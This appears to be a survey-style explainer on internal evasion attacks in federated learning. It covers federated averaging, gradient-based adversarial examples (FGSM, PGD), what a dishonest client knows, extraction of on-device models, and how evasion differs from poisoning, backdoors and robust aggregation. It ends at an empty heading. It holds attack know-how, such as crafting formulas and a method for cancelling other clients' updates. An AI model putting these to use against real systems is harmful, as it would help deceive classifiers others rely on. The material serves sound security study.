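# Adversarial Examples Crafted by Malicious Clients in Federated Learning

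## What are federated learning and adversarial examples?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. Each client, such as a phone, a hospital or a company, computes an update to the model on its own data, and a central server combines the updates. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model misclassifies it. For instance, an altered picture of a stop sign may still look like a stop sign to a driver while a classifier labels it a speed limit sign.

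In federated learning, a client normally holds a copy of the model that the other clients use, so a dishonest client can search its own copy for adversarial examples and send them to the others. Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, call this an internal evasion attack. It is "internal" because the attacker took part in the training, and "evasion" because the attacker feeds misleading inputs to a finished model without changing it. In one of their examples, a client uses its own email spam filter to compose messages that get past the other clients' filters.

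*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Google, introduced the name "federated learning" and the basic algorithm. The aim was to learn from the photographs and typed text on people's phones. Because this data is private and there is a lot of it, the paper proposed leaving it on the phones and collecting only model updates. Google later used the method in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple in its QuickType keyboard, according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). The survey distinguishes two settings. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or similar devices, possibly billions of them. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations, such as hospitals or banks, typically between 2 and 100 of them.

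### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. The model is a long list of numbers, its weights, written w. Training repeats the same round hundreds or thousands of times:

1. The server selects some of the clients. Among phones it may consider only those that are idle, charging and on free wi-fi.
2. The server sends the current weights to every selected client.
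3. Each client k starts from those weights and trains on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, computes how each weight should change to reduce the loss (a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are), changes the weights a little in that direction, and goes on to the next batch. It ends with weights of its own, w_k.
4. The clients return their results, and the server takes the weighted average as the new shared model:

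w = Σ p_k w_k, with p_k = n_k / n

Here n_k is the number of training examples client k holds and n is the total over the clients taking part, so a client with more data has more influence on the average. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and after local training one weight is 1, 2 and 3 in their respective copies of the model. The new shared value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.5.

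Averaging the weights of separately trained neural networks does not always produce a useful network. McMahan and colleagues averaged two networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was bad when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. In FedAvg, step 2 gives all the selected clients the same starting weights. This broadcast is therefore hard to do without, but it also puts the model on every participating client's device. Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023) note in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* that a client can copy the model out of its own device's memory and work on it at leisure.

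How recent that copy is depends on the setting. Most clients in a cross-silo system take part in every round and always have a recent version. A phone may take part only once during training, since the server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices per round out of a million or more, so its owner is left with an outdated model. This difference largely disappears at release. The finished model may go out to hundreds of millions of devices, as Avent and colleagues point out, and anyone who fully controls one of them can read the weights.

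### When the clients' data differ

Data is IID, "independent and identically distributed", when every example is drawn separately from the same source. Federated data is usually non-IID, because one person's photographs or one hospital's patients do not represent everybody's. The survey gives the example of kangaroos, which are found only in Australia or in zoos. Long local training on such data can pull each client's weights towards a solution that suits only that client, and averaging these weights may produce a model that works poorly for all of them.

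Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, proposed a remedy called FedProx. Where a FedAvg client minimises only its local loss F_k(w), a FedProx client minimises

F_k(w) + (μ/2) ‖w − wᵗ‖²

where wᵗ stands for the weights that the server sent at the start of the round. The extra term grows with the squared distance from those weights, so it holds the local model near the global one, and the number μ sets how firmly. With μ = 0 the term vanishes, leaving the local objective of FedAvg.

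In personalised federated learning, each client ends up with its own model instead of the same model as every other client. *Personalized Recommendation Models in Federated Settings* (2025) divides the methods into two families. The first trains a shared model and then adjusts it on each client's data, while the second designs the training from the start so that clients keep some layers, or whole models, to themselves.

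### How an attacker finds an adversarial example

Attacks of this kind are older than federated learning. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, two groups, one led by Christian Szegedy and one by Battista Biggio, independently found in 2013 that an attacker who can inspect a model can compute misleading inputs with the same kind of optimisation used to train it.

A very small classifier shows the principle. Suppose a spam filter describes each message by three numbers, multiplies them by the weights 3, −2 and 1, and adds up the products. A positive score means spam. For the message (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) the score is

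3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.9

and the filter blocks it. Now let the sender change each number by at most 0.2. To lower the score as far as possible, the sender moves every number against the sign of its weight: the first and third go down, the second goes up. The message becomes (0.3, 0.6, 0.0), and the score is 0.9 − 1.2 + 0 = −0.3. The filter lets it through. The score fell by 0.2 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 1.2, and no other change within the limit could have lowered it further.

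A neural network has no single weight for each input number, but the gradient of the loss can take the weight's place. In training, the gradient tells how the loss responds to each of the model's weights. The attacker holds the weights fixed and computes instead how the loss responds to each number in the input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

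x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss. The attacker runs the input through the model, computes the gradient ∇ₓL backwards through the layers, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every input number by ε in the direction that raises the loss. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that in practice the attacker also clips the result to the valid range, which for an ordinary image is 0 to 255 per value. Computing the gradient requires θ, which a federated client receives.

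On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues made a simple classifier fail on 99.9% of test images and a stronger network fail on 89.4%, using ε = 0.25 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. People can still read the digits after this change because they are nearly black and white. For larger photographs, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change a network's answer, which is about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record.

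They explain that such small budgets work because many tiny changes add up. If a linear classifier has n inputs and its weights have average size m, changing every input by ε can shift the score by ε × m × n. In the spam filter, that is 0.2 × 2 × 3 = 1.2. With 3,072 inputs, as in a small colour photograph, and weights of the same average size, a change of about 0.0002 per input shifts the score by the same amount. Random noise of that size would barely change the score, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel out.

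The one-step attack is the best possible attack on a linear classifier within its perturbation limit, but it is only an approximation for a neural network, and its accuracy is open to dispute. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear along the attack direction than along random ones, which contradicts the assumption that they behave linearly near an input. The attack still often works, but a single large step can overshoot.

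Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking several small steps and recomputing the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, one step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where xᵗ is the input after t steps and α is the step size. The attacker begins at a random point within the permitted distance of the original image, computes the gradient there, and moves each pixel by α. The projection Π then brings the result back within the limit: any pixel that has strayed further than ε from its original value returns to exactly ε away. Then the attacker repeats the step. (The word "descent" is a convention. The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.) For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they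 trained against seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the 0 to 255 scale.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst input within the limit. As evidence that it comes close, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but with very similar losses, and none reached a far higher loss than the rest. They concede that isolated worse points may exist but argue that gradient-based methods are unlikely to find them.

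### Budgets and norms

The limit ε is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change. The two most common are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single input number, and the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel by up to ε at once, while an ℓ2 budget limits the combined change, which the attacker can concentrate on the pixels that matter most.

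The attack on the spam filter succeeded with ε = 0.2 in the ℓ∞ norm, but it fails with ε = 0.2 in the ℓ2 norm. Under the ℓ2 norm, the attacker's best move is to shift the inputs in proportion to the weights. This lowers the score by only 0.2 × √(3² + 2² + 1²) ≈ 0.75, to about 0.15, so the filter still blocks the message. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes an ℓ2 version of the one-step attack, in which the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign.

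The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, about 3% of a pixel's range. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that even this is unrealistically strong, since simple detectors identify the altered images almost perfectly. Kim and colleagues use an ℓ2 budget of 4.5 for their federated experiments. If pixels range from 0 to 1, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, so a budget of 4.5 would be more than two and a half times as large. Success rates from studies with different norms, budgets or pixel scales are therefore not directly comparable.

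### Robust accuracy and the attacker's knowledge

Robust accuracy is the share of adversarial examples that a model classifies correctly, so a low figure means a successful attack. Kim and colleagues measure it between federated clients by crafting adversarial examples from one client's data on that client's model and counting how many another client's model classifies correctly.

A model's robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist adversarial examples, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps and 45.8% against PGD with twenty. Any such figure is an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark, was created because published evaluations so often overestimated robustness.

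An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the victim's model fully, while a black-box attacker has no knowledge of it but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. On the same network, seven-step PGD reduced accuracy to 50.0% when it used the network's own weights, but only to 64.2% when the examples were computed on a separately trained copy and transferred to it.

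Researchers use "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" differently. NIST calls attackers white-box only if they know the training data as well as the model and its weights, and would call those who know only the model and its weights grey-box. Work on federated learning mostly classifies attackers by their knowledge of the weights alone, because the gradient depends on them. On that basis, Kim and colleagues call a client's knowledge of the others white-box under FedAvg, grey-box under personalised training, and black-box if every client trains alone. Avent and colleagues add "stale whitebox" for a phone that has seen an earlier version of the model. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, describe a FedProx client as a black-box attacker because its local weights need not match the victim's. This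 is a loose use of the term, because both clients start each round they take part in from the same global model, and the extra term in FedProx keeps their weights near it.

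## What does the malicious participant know, and what does it do with it?

The attacker's goal is to make another client's model misclassify an input that the attacker has prepared. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker joins the federation, or takes control of a client that already belongs to it. It receives the task and the initial model.
2. It takes part in training as agreed. It trains on its own data and returns genuine updates. It sees every version of the model that the server sends it, but never the other clients' data.
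3. It keeps a copy of the model. From here on it can stay in the federation or leave.
4. It crafts adversarial examples on that copy, for instance with PGD. It can try as many inputs as it likes and keep only those that fool the copy.
5. It delivers these inputs to a victim, whose own model processes them.

The attacker has most power in the fourth step. Kim and colleagues point out that neither the server nor the other clients can detect the crafting during training, because the attacker can do it on its own machine after training has ended. Queyrut and colleagues note that the attacker can read the gradient it needs from memory while the device is training, and can otherwise calculate it from the weights and the model's intermediate values. In the fifth step, by contrast, taking part in the training gives the attacker no advantage. It cannot alter the victim's model, so it has to get its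 input to that model by an ordinary route, such as an email.

Kim and colleagues study only untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as a success. This is enough for a spammer, since the only wrong label for spam is "not spam". With road signs, the choice of wrong label matters. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign may drive on, while one that mistakes it for a "give way" sign will at least slow down. An attacker who needs a particular wrong label will succeed no more often than one who accepts any.

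### What taking part reveals

How much the attacker knows about the victim's model depends on whether it took part and on how the clients train. Kim and colleagues set this out in a table:

| Attacker | Each client trains alone | FedAvg | Personalised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | black-box | white-box | grey-box |
| Outsider | black-box | black-box | black-box |

Under FedAvg, all clients end up with the same model, so the attacker's copy is identical to the victim's. The attacker does not need to know who the victim is or what data the victim holds. An input that fools the attacker's copy will fool every client running the same version.

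The personalised method in the table is FedEM, in which the clients jointly train a few component models and each client mixes them in its own proportions:

h_c = Σ π_c,m h_m

Here h_m is component m, and π_c,m is the weight that client c gives it. With three components, the attacker's weights might be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the victim's 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The attacker's knowledge is grey-box because it knows the components, which the server sends to everyone, but can only guess at the victim's weights, which the victim works out from its own data.

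When clients train alone, they share nothing, and a "participant" is just someone with data for the same task, who can use their own model as a surrogate much as an outsider would. In the experiments, Kim and colleagues gave the outsider a separate model, also trained with FedAvg but from a different random seed. A real outsider would seldom have access to a model trained by a whole federation.

Colluding attackers gain little under FedAvg, because a second copy of the same model adds no information. Under personalised learning, each colluder holds a different mixture, so Kim and colleagues also tested groups of up to three attackers, who averaged the perturbations they had computed on their separate models.

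The table leaves out the release of the finished model, which may give the same weights to people who never took part, so "outsider" here means someone with no copy of the model. It also leaves out the age of a participant's copy. For phones, where a participant may hold only an outdated version, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz et al.) attributes full white-box access during training only to an attacker with a large pool of devices, some of which the server is likely to select.

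*Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) uses "white-box" for what a client can see, and judges it unrealistic to assume that an attacker also knows how the server aggregates the updates. That knowledge matters for some poisoning attacks, but an evasion attacker needs only the resulting model.

### Four versions of the attacker

Four groups have studied this threat directly, and they make different assumptions about what the attacker has. The weakest attacker appears in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023). It controls some of the clients, which behave well throughout training. It then pools these clients' data, trains a surrogate model on it, and crafts adversarial examples against the surrogate without inspecting the federated model.

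| Paper | What the attacker keeps | The victim's model | Number of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | its data and its trained model | identical under FedAvg, related under personalised learning | one, or a few colluding |
| Queyrut and colleagues | a copy of the model, read from memory | identical | one is enough |
| Li and colleagues | only its data | unknown, in some tests even its architecture | usually a group |
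| Xiong and colleagues | its data and its local model | trained with FedProx, so it may differ | one is enough |

According to Li and colleagues, the attacker benefits from taking part because its data helped to shape the victim's model. An attacker without such data could send inputs to the deployed model and learn from its answers. In their main set-up, with 100 clients, this attacker would need 500 queries to label as many examples as a single client holds. The operator might charge for the queries or notice them.

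Queyrut and colleagues give their attacker the most access to the model. *Pelta* (Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni, 2023), the shorter first version of their work, assumes full access because this is the hardest case to defend against, and they wanted to test a defence that hides part of the model in secure hardware. They also mention a limit that the other papers don't. An attacker who acts during training must finish before the next versions of the model make its copy obsolete.

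Xiong and colleagues allow the attacker to be a former client, which is realistic because people uninstall apps and companies leave consortia. But their mathematical analysis does not cover this case, since it assumes that attacker and victim began the latest round from the same global weights, and a client that left earlier did not receive those weights. They also describe the attacker's knowledge inconsistently, calling the setting "black-box" in their threat model and "gray-box", which fits better, in their experiments.

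An attack that uses the victim's exact weights approximates the worst case, while one that uses only the attacker's data shows how much danger remains if clients cannot access the model.

### Is this attacker "Byzantine"?

The term "Byzantine" comes from the Byzantine generals problem, which Lamport and colleagues described in 1982. The problem is how the members of a distributed system can agree when some of them, or the messages between them, are unreliable. Blanchard and colleagues studied it for distributed machine learning in 2017. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) explains that a Byzantine client in that setting need not be malicious. Software bugs, transmission errors or unusual data can also lead a client to send a defective update.

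Kairouz and colleagues define Byzantine clients by their worst possible behavior, which is sending the server arbitrary values. The evasion attacker trivially meets this definition, because arbitrary values include the ones the protocol asks for. The term is commonly used more narrowly. *Power to the Clients* (2025) describes Byzantine clients as departing from the protocol by submitting malicious or anomalous updates, and Xiong and colleagues list Byzantine attacks and evasion attacks as separate categories. An attacker that sends only genuine updates is not Byzantine in this narrower sense.

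The narrower usage is more helpful because people may otherwise expect too much of a "Byzantine-robust" system. Such a system limits how much bad updates can harm the trained model, usually through robust aggregation. If the attacker's updates are all genuine, the system has nothing to filter out and delivers an accurate model to every client, including the attacker.

Queyrut and colleagues call their attacker "honest-but-curious", a standard term in security research for a party that follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, use the term for a server that runs federated learning correctly but reconstructs what people typed from the updates their phones send. That server does its harm as soon as it learns something, whereas the evasion attacker still has to use what it learned against a victim, so "honest" describes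 only its conduct during training.

### Can a client really get at the model?

Li and colleagues defend their weak attacker by pointing to deployed apps. A person has to install Google's keyboard, Gboard, to take part in training it, and the researchers argue that the company running such a system will encrypt or encapsulate the training on the phone. An attacker would have to hack the app, or intercept and decrypt its traffic, which they consider impractical. In their pseudocode, the server sends the global model to the corrupted clients, so their argument depends entirely on the app keeping the model from the phone's owner.

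Queyrut and colleagues treat copying the model from the device's memory as the normal case. Kairouz and colleagues agree that black-box assumptions generally do not suit federated learning, because the server broadcasts the model.

For Gboard, the evidence goes against Li and colleagues. Suliman and Leith had already extracted the app's next-word model and its parameters, and used it as the global model in their experiments. It is a recurrent network with a 9,502-word vocabulary. The model in a released app may be older than the version in training, but this hardly matters for evasion, because the victims' phones run the released model too.

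Other apps have not been much better protected. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) stored their models unencrypted. The researchers ran the apps with encrypted models on their own phone and searched its memory for the decrypted models. They report that this worked for 66% of the protected apps. They deliberately kept the method simple, to match what a knowledgeable but not especially skilled attacker could do.

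A later, larger study gives Li and colleagues some support. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reports that the study's researchers extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Taking models out of the app's installation package worked for almost half of them. Methods that read the device's memory or measured side channels (indirect signals that a computation gives off) worked on test systems but often failed on real apps. Queyrut and colleagues have in mind copying the model from memory, which may take more work than their description suggests.

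Models are harder to extract from Apple's devices. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) examines the models built into Apple's operating systems, including one that sorts text messages into promotional and transactional. Apple does not document the models' file format, and extracting them systematically requires either firmware images or a jailbroken device (one whose owner has removed Apple's restrictions). The researchers used both and converted the models into a form they could load and attack.

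Most of the models in these studies were probably trained centrally and shipped to phones. Federated learning makes concealment harder, if anything, because the app has to train the model on the device as well as run it. The dispute is also mainly about phones, whereas a hospital or bank that trains on its own servers will usually control the software that handles the weights, so an insider there may not need to break into anything. A defender should therefore assume that a determined participant can obtain the model.

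### Getting the input to the victim

Kim and colleagues' main example is the spam filter, a convenient target because anyone can send an email and the filter processes whatever arrives. They also mention recommendation systems, which an attacker might manipulate for money. Sun and colleagues describe more generally what an attacker could do with a stolen model, such as get past fingerprint recognition, where the attacker would present the altered input in person.

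Queyrut and colleagues imagine a client that computes adversarial stickers and puts them on road signs. Every passing vehicle that uses the collaboratively trained model then misreads the signs, which may lead to an accident. In the attack Xiong and colleagues describe, the attacker may spread its examples widely or send them to a chosen victim, and the attack takes effect when the victim's model processes them.

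All of these routes involve a step that the experiments skip. A sticker has to work from different distances and in different light, and it changes a small part of the scene a great deal, whereas the attacks that Queyrut and colleagues tested change every pixel of a digital image slightly, by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 for their smaller images. Kim and colleagues include news articles among their datasets, but their classifier receives each article as a list of numbers, and the attack alters those numbers. A spammer would still have to find words that produce the altered numbers and get the message across.

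Queyrut and colleagues themselves call the road-sign scenario "conjectured". The experiments in all four papers use public datasets, so they measure what happens after an altered input reaches a model, but don't show how hard it would be to get that input into a working system.

### When each party holds part of every input

The examples so far have been of horizontal federated learning, in which clients hold different examples of the same kind. Each client has its own emails, and each email is complete. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different information about the same people or objects. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that wants to detect card fraud. The bank knows the transactions and which were fraudulent, while a payment company knows how the customers behave and what devices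 they use.

Neither can classify a transaction alone. Each party m runs its own features x_m through its own model f_m and sends the result, called an embedding, to a server. The server joins the embeddings and feeds them to a top model f₀, which makes the prediction:

p = f₀(f₁(x₁), f₂(x₂), …)

The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) discusses attacks on vertical federated learning under evasion, together with the attack of Kim and colleagues, but the attacker's position is almost reversed between the two settings. In the horizontal setting, the attacker has the victim's model but must find a way to deliver an input to it. In the vertical setting, a corrupt party contributes to every prediction, so it already has a way to deliver its input, but it does not have the other parties' models or the top model.

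It can make up for this by watching the results. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning*, study an attacker that intercepts the messages between some of the clients and the server. It adds a perturbation η to the embeddings and sees the prediction that comes back. Since it cannot compute a gradient, it estimates one from n random changes δ_j, scaled by a small number σ:

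∇L(η) ≈ (1/σn) Σ δ_j L(η + σδ_j)

The attacker tries each random change, observes the loss L, and gives more weight in the sum to changes with a higher loss. It then moves η in whichever direction serves its goal, such as getting a loan approved for an unqualified customer. Every trial uses a query, and the system limits the number of queries for each case. Yao and colleagues' attacker also learns from earlier rounds which clients are the most useful to corrupt. They describe earlier work in which Pang and colleagues found inputs that let one corrupt party control the joint result, whatever features the others supplied.

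Huang and colleagues' attacker is the payment company. It trains honestly, as Li and colleagues' clients do, and builds a surrogate of the bank's top model. It then adds the same fixed perturbations to its own data and model for every customer. In their tests, this lowered the accuracy of the bank's predictions by 34.49% on average. Unlike the horizontal attacker, the company breaks the protocol by doing this, because the protocol includes making predictions together. The bank can therefore check for tampering. Huang and colleagues propose recomputing a random sample of the company's contributions using secure hardware, and calculate that the bank would detect the tampering with 99.99% probability once it affected more than 5.4% of predictions.

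## How does this differ from poisoning the training updates?

A poisoner damages the model during training, so every client receives a bad one, whereas an internal evader leaves the model as it is. Research on dishonest clients and the defences that federated systems use against them have mostly dealt with poisoning.

### Data poisoning, model poisoning and backdoors

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts its own training examples and lets the client's software compute an update from them as usual. A simple form is label flipping, such as marking spam as "not spam". In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update itself. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) explain in *Back to the Drawing Board* that a model poisoner can send any update it likes but must first break into the client's software. Data poisoning doesn't require that access, but it limits the attacker to updates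 that some set of examples would produce.

Attackers can use either method for untargeted poisoning or to plant a backdoor. Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's accuracy on everyone's ordinary inputs. A backdoor leaves that accuracy intact and makes the model misclassify only inputs with a certain feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a mark the attacker adds, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, or something that occurs naturally, such as stripes in the background of a photograph of a car.

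Backdoors are the form of poisoning closest to evasion, because both attacks use a special input to fool a trained model that otherwise works well. A backdoor attacker trains a weakness into the model, while an evader finds one that honest training left there. Kim, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, regard a pixel-pattern backdoor as strictly weaker than evasion. The evader can choose a new wrong label for each input, while the backdoor attacker is limited to the label it planted, and a partly planted backdoor works less well. However, a backdoor has the practical advantage that anyone who knows the trigger can use it without a copy of the model.

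| Attack | When it happens | What the attacker alters | Victims | Corrupted clients needed | What the server can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | training | its training data | usually all clients | usually many | an update computed from bad data |
| Model poisoning | training | its update | usually all clients | one may be enough under plain averaging | the altered update |
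| Backdoor | training, with use later | its data or update, and often the later input | clients that receive an input with the trigger | sometimes only one or two | the update, but not the trigger |
| Internal evasion | after training, or alongside it | only the input | clients that receive the input | one | genuine updates |

Surveys do not always have a category for internal evasion, the attack in the last row. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* has a table that classifies ten attacks by phase, intent and type of adversary. It attributes model poisoning to insiders, data poisoning to insiders or outsiders, and evasion only to outsiders, who carry it out in one shot. Internal evasion contradicts that last entry, since the attacker gets its copy of the model by participating. The survey says that its table gives only the most typical form of each attack, and its text describes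 the internal attacks of Kim and colleagues. But someone who chose defences from the table alone would conclude that participants are dangerous only while the model is training.

### Robust aggregation

Under plain averaging, a single client can move the shared model arbitrarily far. Suppose that four honest clients send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0 for one weight, and a poisoner sends −10. The average is −1.2, so the weight moves in the wrong direction, although each honest update would raise it by about 1.

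Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that gives outlying updates little or no influence. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, define several such rules. Some of them depend on f̂, the server's estimate of how many of the n clients are Byzantine. With f̂ = 1, three common rules treat the example as follows:

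- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately, which here is 1.0. It does not use f̂.
- The trimmed mean deletes the f̂ largest and f̂ smallest values for each weight and averages the remaining n − 2f̂. It drops −10 and 1.1, and the average of the rest is about 0.97.
- Krum selects one client's entire update, the one with the smallest total distance to its n − f̂ nearest neighbours, counting itself. An update of 1.0 has a total of 0 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, while −10 has a total of 0 + 10.9 + 11 + 11 = 32.9. Krum returns 1.0.

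If an evader takes the poisoner's place, it trains on its own data and sends an honest update of 1.0. The updates are then 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0, and the average, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all give 1.0, so there is no malicious update to remove. Even if the server discarded the evader's update, it would still send the evader the next version of the model, which is all the evader wants. Kim and colleagues write only that defences of this kind "may not be effective" against internal evasion, which is too cautious when the attacker follows the protocol.

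A server might be tempted to set its rule more strictly to be on the safe side. Chen and colleagues prove that this has a price. They measure a rule's error as the squared distance between its result and the average of the honest updates, relative to how much the honest updates vary. If f clients are really Byzantine and the server's estimate f̂ is at least that high, the best possible guarantee on this error grows in proportion to

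f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

An evader sends no bad updates, so f = 0. With 40 clients, raising f̂ from 4 to 10 triples the ratio f̂/(40 − f̂), from 4/36 to 10/30, without making evasion any harder. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and non-IID data. Accuracy was 86.6% with plain averaging and with the trimmed mean, 84.2% with the median and only 46.9% with Krum.

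Setting f̂ too low is worse. If a second client in the example also sends −10, a trimmed mean with f̂ = 1 removes only one of them and returns −2.7. Chen and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large when f̂ is too low. No rule works once half or more of the clients are Byzantine. Poisoners can also adapt to the rule. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) describes an attacker that uses feedback from the aggregation to adjust how well it disguises its updates, and reports higher success rates against nine robust rules.

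### Hiding the updates or inspecting them

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but not any single update. It protects clients from a server that tries to reconstruct their data, but not from each other, because every client still receives the sum as a working model. It also makes poisoning harder to catch, since the server cannot compare individual updates.

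Auditing takes the opposite approach and examines each client's contribution. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* describes several methods. A server can compare the directions of the updates to detect one attacker posing as several clients. It can exclude clients that report suspicious losses. It can also score how much each client has improved the model, in order to catch free-riders, who collect the model without training. An evader with ordinary data passes all of these checks because it has trained properly and its update has improved the model. If its data are unusual, an audit may flag it, but the same would happen to an honest client with those data.

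Auditing also lets the server see honest clients' updates. In their work on unhardening, Kim and colleagues cite a result that an aggregation method can have only two of three properties: robustness to bad updates, privacy for the clients and low communication overhead. A federation that gives up some privacy to inspect updates gains protection against poisoning but not against evasion.

### How many clients must the attacker control?

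Papers on untargeted poisoning often assume that the attacker controls a fifth or more of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues, who include two researchers at Google, argue that this is unrealistic for large systems. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. Buying them at the $25 each that the researchers assume would cost more than $6 billion. An attacker could instead hijack other people's phones, but would have to avoid detection and keep the malware compatible with an app that changes often. They point out that anyone able to do that could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

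"Back to the Drawing Board" considers 0.1% of clients a practical limit for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. For Gboard, that would still mean a million phones for data poisoning and 100,000 for model poisoning. At these levels, even with plain averaging, data poisoning lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning lowered it to 82.9%. With robust aggregation rules, accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point. The paper attributes these small effects mainly to sampling. If the server selects 50 clients per round and 0.01% of all clients are corrupt, only about one round in 200 includes a corrupt client.

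Xiong and colleagues use these findings to argue that evasion is the "more operable" attack. An evader needs only one client, however large the federation is, and it doesn't matter how often the server selects that client, provided that it gets a usable copy of the model. (The attacker of Li, Gao and Wang, which works without the model, usually needs several.)

The evidence that poisoning is weak is too narrow to support this argument. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted poisoning, and targeted attacks can work with far fewer clients. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* reports an experiment by Fung and colleagues in which two fake clients caused a model to classify 96.2% of handwritten 1s as 7s. Shejwalkar and colleagues also measured damage by the best accuracy the model reached in any round, so an attack that ruined the model late in training would barely affect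 their results.

The protection from sampling also depends on how many clients are selected per round. They selected 25 to 50 in their large-system experiments, but note that real systems may select up to 5,000. If 0.01% of clients are corrupt, a round of 5,000 has a 39% chance of including at least one. They found that larger rounds make model poisoning more effective under plain averaging, but not under robust rules.

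In cross-silo systems, the argument from numbers mostly doesn't apply. One hospital in a federation of five is 20% of the clients and takes part in every round. *Power to the Clients* shows that such a client can erase what the others contribute if the server simply adds up the updates. The attacker compares the current global model with the previous one to work out the sum of all the updates in the last round, then subtracts its own update to get everyone else's. In the next round, it sends an update that cancels these out and adds its own training. If it repeats this every round, the final model is almost the same as if the attacker had trained it alone, except that it still includes the others' contributions from the last round.

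Shejwalkar and colleagues think poisoning is unlikely in cross-silo systems for a different reason. The clients are organisations that are bound by contracts and use professionally maintained software. In their experiments, data poisoning had no effect in this setting. A contract may deter an evader less than a poisoner, since the evader's updates leave no evidence of wrongdoing.

Evasion is therefore easier for an attacker who wants to get particular inputs past a model that millions of phones share, because the attacker has to break into one phone instead of 100,000. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the phone's working model is separate from the one in training, which hinders a poisoner who wants to follow the training, but not an evader. However, an evader has to craft and deliver every input, and harms only those who receive them. A company that wanted to make a competitor's service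 slightly worse for all its users would still need poisoning. Among a handful of hospitals or banks, either attack may take only one dishonest member. Xiong and colleagues ran their experiments with 10 or 100 clients, so their case for evasion in very large systems rests on reasoning about the effort required, not on measurements.

### Adversarial examples as poison

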